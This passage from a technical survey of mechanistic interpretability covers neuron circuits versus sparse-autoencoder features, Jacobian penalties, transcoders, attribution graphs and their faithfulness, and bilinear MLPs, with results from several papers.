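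The group concluded that connections between ordinary SAEs cannot be chained into a full explanation, and that dictionaries spanning several layers are probably necessary. Five prompts and a few top connections are weak evidence for this. The failure could come from the dictionaries, the gradients, or the assumption that a few connections carry most of the effect, and the experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

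### Circuits made of neurons

SAEs became popular partly because circuits made of neurons seemed too dense to explain anything. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on the subject–verb agreement sentences of Marks and colleagues. For each sentence type, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 others to test it. As in the earlier work, they replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. They also removed the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

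Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output. The activation function does not act on those coordinates, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to be meaningful on its own. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations before the output matrix, and the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. This may account for much of the gap that Marks and colleagues found between neurons and features.

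With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The difference vanished when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which freezes the gates. Keeping about 200 neurons then preserved almost all of the preference, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. The comparison was fair to the SAEs and may have favoured them, because a circuit of SAE features could include a reconstruction error as a single node, however much information it carried. Further tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters supported this conclusion.

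Individual neurons could also be meaningful. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron usually changed the answer from the capital to the state. But Arora and colleagues chose these neurons by hand, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

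Their results weaken the case for explaining a behaviour through SAE features, because researchers can trace the output directly to neurons. They do not show that an SAE feature takes input from only a few neurons. A feature's encoder can put weight on thousands of neurons even if only a few of them have different activations in a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. The rest would contribute about the same amount in both sentences, so their contributions would cancel out when the sentences are compared.

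Explaining why a feature is active on one input but not on a similar one may therefore not require tracing all of its neurons. One could rank the neurons by how much each changes the feature's raw score between the two inputs, then count how many are needed to reproduce most of the difference. The count could vary between architectures, since Llama's gated MLPs may have sparser activations than the GELU models in the earlier traces.

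The connections between neurons were much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, removed the weakest connections and measured how much of the behaviour remained. They needed about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80 per cent of it, an average of 100 inputs per neuron.

### Whether the model or the dictionary is dense

If dense connections came only from how researchers train SAEs, better training should remove them without losing anything. The benchmark of Fillingham and colleagues can be used to test this because they computed two scores. The usual score compares predictions with those of the original model, so it gets worse when the SAEs reconstruct badly. The second compares them with predictions made with the same SAEs before any connections are cut, so it comes closer to measuring sparsity alone.

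At layer 1, a small penalty improved both scores, lowering the usual one by 24.5 per cent and the second by 48 per cent. At layer 2, the best penalty lowered them by about 10 and 31 per cent. The MLPs were the same throughout, so part of the density of connections between ordinary SAEs at these layers must have come from the dictionaries.

With the largest penalty, the two scores moved apart:

| Layer | Usual score, relative to no penalty | Second score, relative to no penalty |
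|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 4.8 times | 0.34 times |
| 2 | 2.6 times | 0.09 times |
| 3 | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |

At layer 2, the remaining connections became extremely sparse because the SAEs no longer represented the model well and left out part of what it does. At layer 3, every penalty they tried made both scores worse. They suggest that this layer may be less suited to the method, or that the right penalty lay outside the range they tested.

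How sparse the connections are also depends on the model's weights. Farnik and colleagues repeated their training on transformers with randomly reset weights. Connections were always much sparser in the trained models, and the penalty helped trained models more. If a dictionary could create sparse connections regardless of the MLP, it should have done about as well on random weights. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because activations in a random model also have a different distribution, but it suggests that training gives MLPs some sparse structure that a dictionary can capture.

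Both the model and the dictionary therefore contribute to the density of connections. Ordinary SAEs add connections that a better pair of dictionaries can avoid, at least at some layers, but no dictionary tested makes the connections very sparse while still reproducing the model well. The 100 inputs per neuron in Llama also suggest that the model itself contributes, since no dictionary was involved. Nobody has measured how much each source contributes for the apostrophe feature in GELU-2L. One could retrain the SAEs around that model's second MLP with a Jacobian penalty, find the feature that responds to the same apostrophes, and count how many active input features are needed to reproduce that feature's score.

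## Replacing the MLP to make the attribution exact

A linearisation at one token may not describe how two features are connected at another. Dunefsky and two colleagues raised this objection to their own method, which they had used with a fourth co-author to trace features in GELU-1L and GELU-2L. In GELU-2L, gradients at strong and weak examples of the same feature were indeed almost unrelated.

Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Analysing its effect on one input does not show whether it always has that effect, or whether a feature for English surnames would have the same one. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general answer, but it hides how much the connection matters on any particular input. To separate what holds in general from what holds on a particular input, they replaced the MLP with a network that is easier to trace.

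### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input $x$. Each hidden unit is a feature with an encoder direction $e_m$, a bias $b_m$ and a decoder direction $d_m$:

$$f_m(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_m \cdot x + b_m), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_m f_m(x)\, d_m .$$

Training minimises $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_m f_m(x)$. The second term penalises hidden-layer activations so that few features are active at once, whereas the Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues penalise the connections between two dictionaries. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the transcoder 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

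A transcoder feature is computed directly from the MLP's input $x$, unlike an SAE feature on the MLP's output, and its only nonlinearity is its own ReLU. Its pre-activation is therefore linear in $x$, so no pull-back through the MLP is needed.

Let $e$ be the encoder direction of a feature in a later layer. The output of an earlier MLP is one of the terms in the stream that this feature reads. Replacing that MLP with its own transcoder gives

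$$e \cdot \text{MLP}_{\text{earlier}} \approx e \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_m f_m\, (e \cdot d_m) .$$

The contribution of earlier feature $m$ is $f_m\,(e \cdot d_m)$. The activity $f_m$ depends on the input, but the dot product $e \cdot d_m$ depends only on trained weights. The tangent linearisation gave a contribution of the same form, $f_m\,(n \cdot d_m)$, but $n$ changed with the base point.

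For the surnames, one can now compare $e \cdot d_m$ for the Polish and English features without choosing an input. If both values are large and positive, both features raise the later feature's pre-activation wherever they are active. The Polish feature activates the later one on its own only when $f_m\,(e \cdot d_m)$ is greater than $-b$, where $b$ is the later feature's bias.

The attribution still depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues treat LayerNorm as multiplication by a constant measured on each input, which rescales all direct contributions to a feature equally, so their order stays the same. Tracing further back through an active feature $m$ gives the new vector $(e \cdot d_m)\, e_m$, while an inactive feature passes nothing on. The input therefore determines which paths exist, but it affects their weights only through the attention patterns and LayerNorm.

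A transcoder can also help trace an existing SAE feature on the MLP's output. If the SAE feature has encoder direction $w$, its raw score is approximately $w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_m f_m\,(w \cdot d_m)$, and one can trace each $f_m$ in turn.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Fixed weights between features are of little use if the features aren't interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M with 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's inputs. The transcoder and SAE had similar sparsity and accuracy. The researchers shuffled the features and judged each from the examples that activated it most, without knowing which dictionary it came from. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

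A gap of three could easily be due to chance. The kinds of features differed more. Of the interpretable SAE features, 16 seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, later found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than SAE features.

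To measure fidelity, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP's output with each dictionary's reconstruction and recorded the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens. At similar sparsity, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs.

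*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE on an MLP whose output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6 per cent higher for the transcoder. This structure suits both methods, but ordinary MLPs may not have it.

### A feature traced without seeing its examples

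Dunefsky and colleagues tested their method by tracing features of GPT-2 Small without reading the text of any prompt, which kept them from searching for a circuit that fitted what they already believed about a feature. They could use activations and attributions on a prompt, but they knew its tokens only by number.

One such trace concerned feature 355 of the layer-8 transcoder, at token 37 of a prompt where it was strongly active:

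- At token 37 itself, the main contributions came from layer-0 features whose de-embeddings ranked variants of the semicolon highest.
- At token 36, there was a contribution from a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967.
- At token 35, there was a contribution from a layer-6 feature. Its largest fixed weights from layer 0 came from a feature for Eastern European surname endings, such as `kowski` and `chenko`, and one for English surnames, such as Burnett and Hawkins.
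- At token 31, there was a contribution from a feature for an opening bracket.

They guessed that feature 355 detects semicolons between academic citations. The top examples confirmed this, and the prompt they had traced contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

The layer-6 feature is a real example of the surname question. Its weights connect it to both kinds of surname, even though the prompt needs to contain only one. The test was less blind than it sounds, because many layer-0 features respond to a single token, so knowing which are active nearly reveals the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran further studies without using the layer-0 features' activations on the prompt.

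### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues extended this approach to trace everything between a prompt and the model's output. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. For each prompt, they build a local replacement model in which

- the transcoder's features replace the MLP neurons,
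- the attention patterns and normalisation divisors keep the values recorded in the original model, and
- a constant error term at every layer and token position adds the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

The only nonlinearities left are the activation functions of the features. Leaving out biases, the pre-activation of feature $t$ is therefore exactly

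$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $s$ runs over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The number $a_s$ is a feature's activity, or 1 for an embedding or error term. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all linear paths from the source to the encoder of $t$, through the residual stream and the attention heads with their fixed patterns. One backward pass gives the weights into a feature if the gradient does not flow through the MLPs, the attention patterns or the divisors. The result is a linear computation graph, which Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph.

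The error terms make the sum correct even if the transcoder approximates the MLP poorly. Suppose an MLP's true output adds 3 to a later feature's pre-activation and the active transcoder features supply 2.4 of this. The error term contributes the remaining 0.6. If the transcoder's output were always zero, the error term would contribute all 3 and the sum would still be correct. An error term has no inputs in the graph, so it cannot be traced further.

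The share of the explanation that passes through error terms is therefore more informative than the sum. With a cross-layer transcoder, 61 per cent of the influence on the output for one example prompt came from the prompt's tokens and the rest from error terms. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, 37 per cent came from the tokens. The normalised reconstruction error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5 per cent for the largest transcoder of an 18-layer research model and 21.7 per cent for the largest transcoder of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

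Ameisen and colleagues also ran the 18-layer model with its transcoder in place of the MLPs, without error terms or frozen attention. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure does not apply to typical text.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph, like the earlier traces, doesn't show how tokens affect those patterns. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend.

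### The same output from a different mechanism

The attributions are exact for the replacement model. The error terms make this model's output match the original's on the unmodified prompt. But the replacement can compute that output differently, and the two models would then respond differently to a change.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately, $|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. By default, they recovered these ReLU units. He then made 5 per cent of the training data a single repeated point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and the transcoders learned a feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$. The original network has no such unit, but using one lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three.

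Such a feature could compute $p\,\text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$. At $x = p$ it correctly outputs exactly $p$. But it attributes the first output coordinate equally to the first three inputs, although only the first input matters in the original network. Setting the second input to zero leaves the first output at 1 in the original network but turns this feature off.

The Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) reveal the difference. For the first three coordinates at $p$, they are

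$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Treating each matrix as a list of nine numbers, their cosine similarity is 0.58, even though the outputs at $p$ are identical.

Adding a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's removed the memorised feature in Olah's toy model. He does not expect the two to match perfectly in real models. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, for example, the MLP's Jacobian contains extra directions that a good transcoder should not reproduce. Olah calls the note very preliminary.

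*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured the same similarity in Gemma 3 4B, an open language model. At a given token, a transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of $d_m e_m^\top$ over its active features. The cosine similarity between this Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3.

Nearly all of this agreement came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron in the MLP. Two thirds of the way through the model, these made up 9 per cent of the dictionary but 64 per cent of feature activations. The neuron features alone had the same similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

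Most of the other features also depended on the random starting point of training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of these were neuron features. A feature that disappears after retraining may not accurately describe how the MLP works.

A similarity of 0.3 is far above chance for such large matrices. Sparsity alone keeps the similarity below 1, because leaving out weakly active neurons changes the Jacobian. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's own most active neurons gave a similarity at least as high as the full transcoder's. A Jacobian describes only the effect of small input changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not use interventions to test these transcoders' faithfulness more broadly.

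Ameisen and colleagues found better agreement in their interventions. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the local replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer, especially in the size of the changes, which they suspect is due to the frozen normalisation. In a separate test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first.

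The 0.8 and the 0.3 do not necessarily conflict. The Jacobian comparison covers only what the MLP computes. If the perturbation test compared whole residual streams, part of its agreement came from the perturbation itself, which the stream carries forward unchanged in both models.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent how many steps a computation takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) describes a toy model that computes Boolean functions by a known mechanism. The transcoders could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits and still match the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features of the first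 layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides any reinforcement among the later features.

It is also uncertain whether a learned replacement is better than the MLP's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders were much better than neurons whose small activations were set to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski first found the same, but then trained a linear correction to the output of the most active neurons. The corrected neurons matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. The comparison of predictions is biased towards the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match them.

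Transcoders isolated some patterns that neurons mixed with others. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase for 75.6 per cent of them, compared with almost none for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents such patterns as separate features.

### Bilinear MLPs and interactions between inputs

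Even a transcoder that works exactly like the MLP would give each feature a pre-activation that is a plain sum. Ameisen and colleagues use addition to show what such a sum cannot do. Suppose a feature should be active exactly when two numbers add up to 5. Because its pre-activation $h$ is a sum of one term for each number,

$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4) .$$

If both terms on the left are above the activation threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. The replacement model therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations of numbers. How two inputs combine then depends on these features' thresholds, which a list of contributions does not show.

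A bilinear MLP makes interactions between inputs explicit. It is a gated MLP without the activation function, so each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers with such layers and analysed SAE features on their outputs. If a feature reads neuron $k$ with weight $r_k$, and the neuron's two input directions are $p_k$ and $q_k$, its raw score is

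$$g(x) = \sum_k r_k\, (p_k \cdot x)(q_k \cdot x) = x^\top Q\, x , \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k r_k \left( p_k q_k^\top + q_k p_k^\top \right) .$$

The score is a quadratic function of the input, and the matrix $Q$ comes from the weights alone. The tangent linearisation at $x$ gives the pulled-back vector $n = 2Qx$. The vector changes with the input, as Dunefsky and colleagues objected, but $Q$ is the same everywhere and determines $n$ at every input. The error of the linearisation is also known exactly:

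$$g(x + \delta) = g(x) + 2\,(Qx) \cdot \delta + \delta^\top Q\, \delta .$$

If the input is a sum of SAE features, $x = \sum_a f_a d_a$, the score becomes $\sum_{a,b} f_a f_b\, (d_a^\top Q\, d_b)$, with one term for every pair of features. A linear attribution assigns only one number to each feature, so it has to split each pair's joint effect between the two features.

Suppose one input feature detects a negation, another detects negative sentiment, and the score is the product of their activities, $f_1 f_2$. When both activities are 1, the score is 1. The tangent gives each feature a credit of 1, and the half rule gives each 0.5. Neither pair of credits shows that both features are required, since two features that acted independently could have the same credits. When only the sentiment feature is active, the tangent gives it no credit. The single entry of $Q$ that connects the two features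 describes all these cases.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar interaction in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its largest interactions were between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words. These features' interactions with themselves were negligible, so the output feature needs both kinds of input, as in a logical "and".

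They also decomposed $Q$ into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which turns the score into a sum of squares, $\sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$. For this feature, two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. A pair of nearly opposite eigenvalues can represent a product. For perpendicular unit directions $s$ and $t$,

$$\lambda \left( \frac{(s + t) \cdot x}{\sqrt{2}} \right)^2 - \lambda \left( \frac{(s - t) \cdot x}{\sqrt{2}} \right)^2 = 2 \lambda\, (s \cdot x)(t \cdot x) .$$

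A sentiment feature alone contributes equally to both squares, which cancel. Adding a negation makes the positive square larger than the negative one.

Pearce and colleagues state that they cherry-picked this circuit. Where the feature was active, the two-eigenvector approximation had a correlation of 0.76 with its activity. Across three language models, most features had a correlation above 0.75 with such an approximation. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44 per cent of the variance unexplained, so although the full matrix is exact, two eigenvectors are often only a rough summary.

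The main drawback is that the model must have bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues found that these reached the same loss as ordinary gated layers when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. Their method also still needs a dictionary, because the output features come from SAEs trained on text.

Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a neuron in an existing gated MLP is approximately bilinear when its activation is large, because GELU and SiLU hardly change a large positive input. The approximation fails when the gate's input is near or below zero. A quadratic description of such an MLP therefore depends on which neurons are strongly active, and this changes from one input to another.
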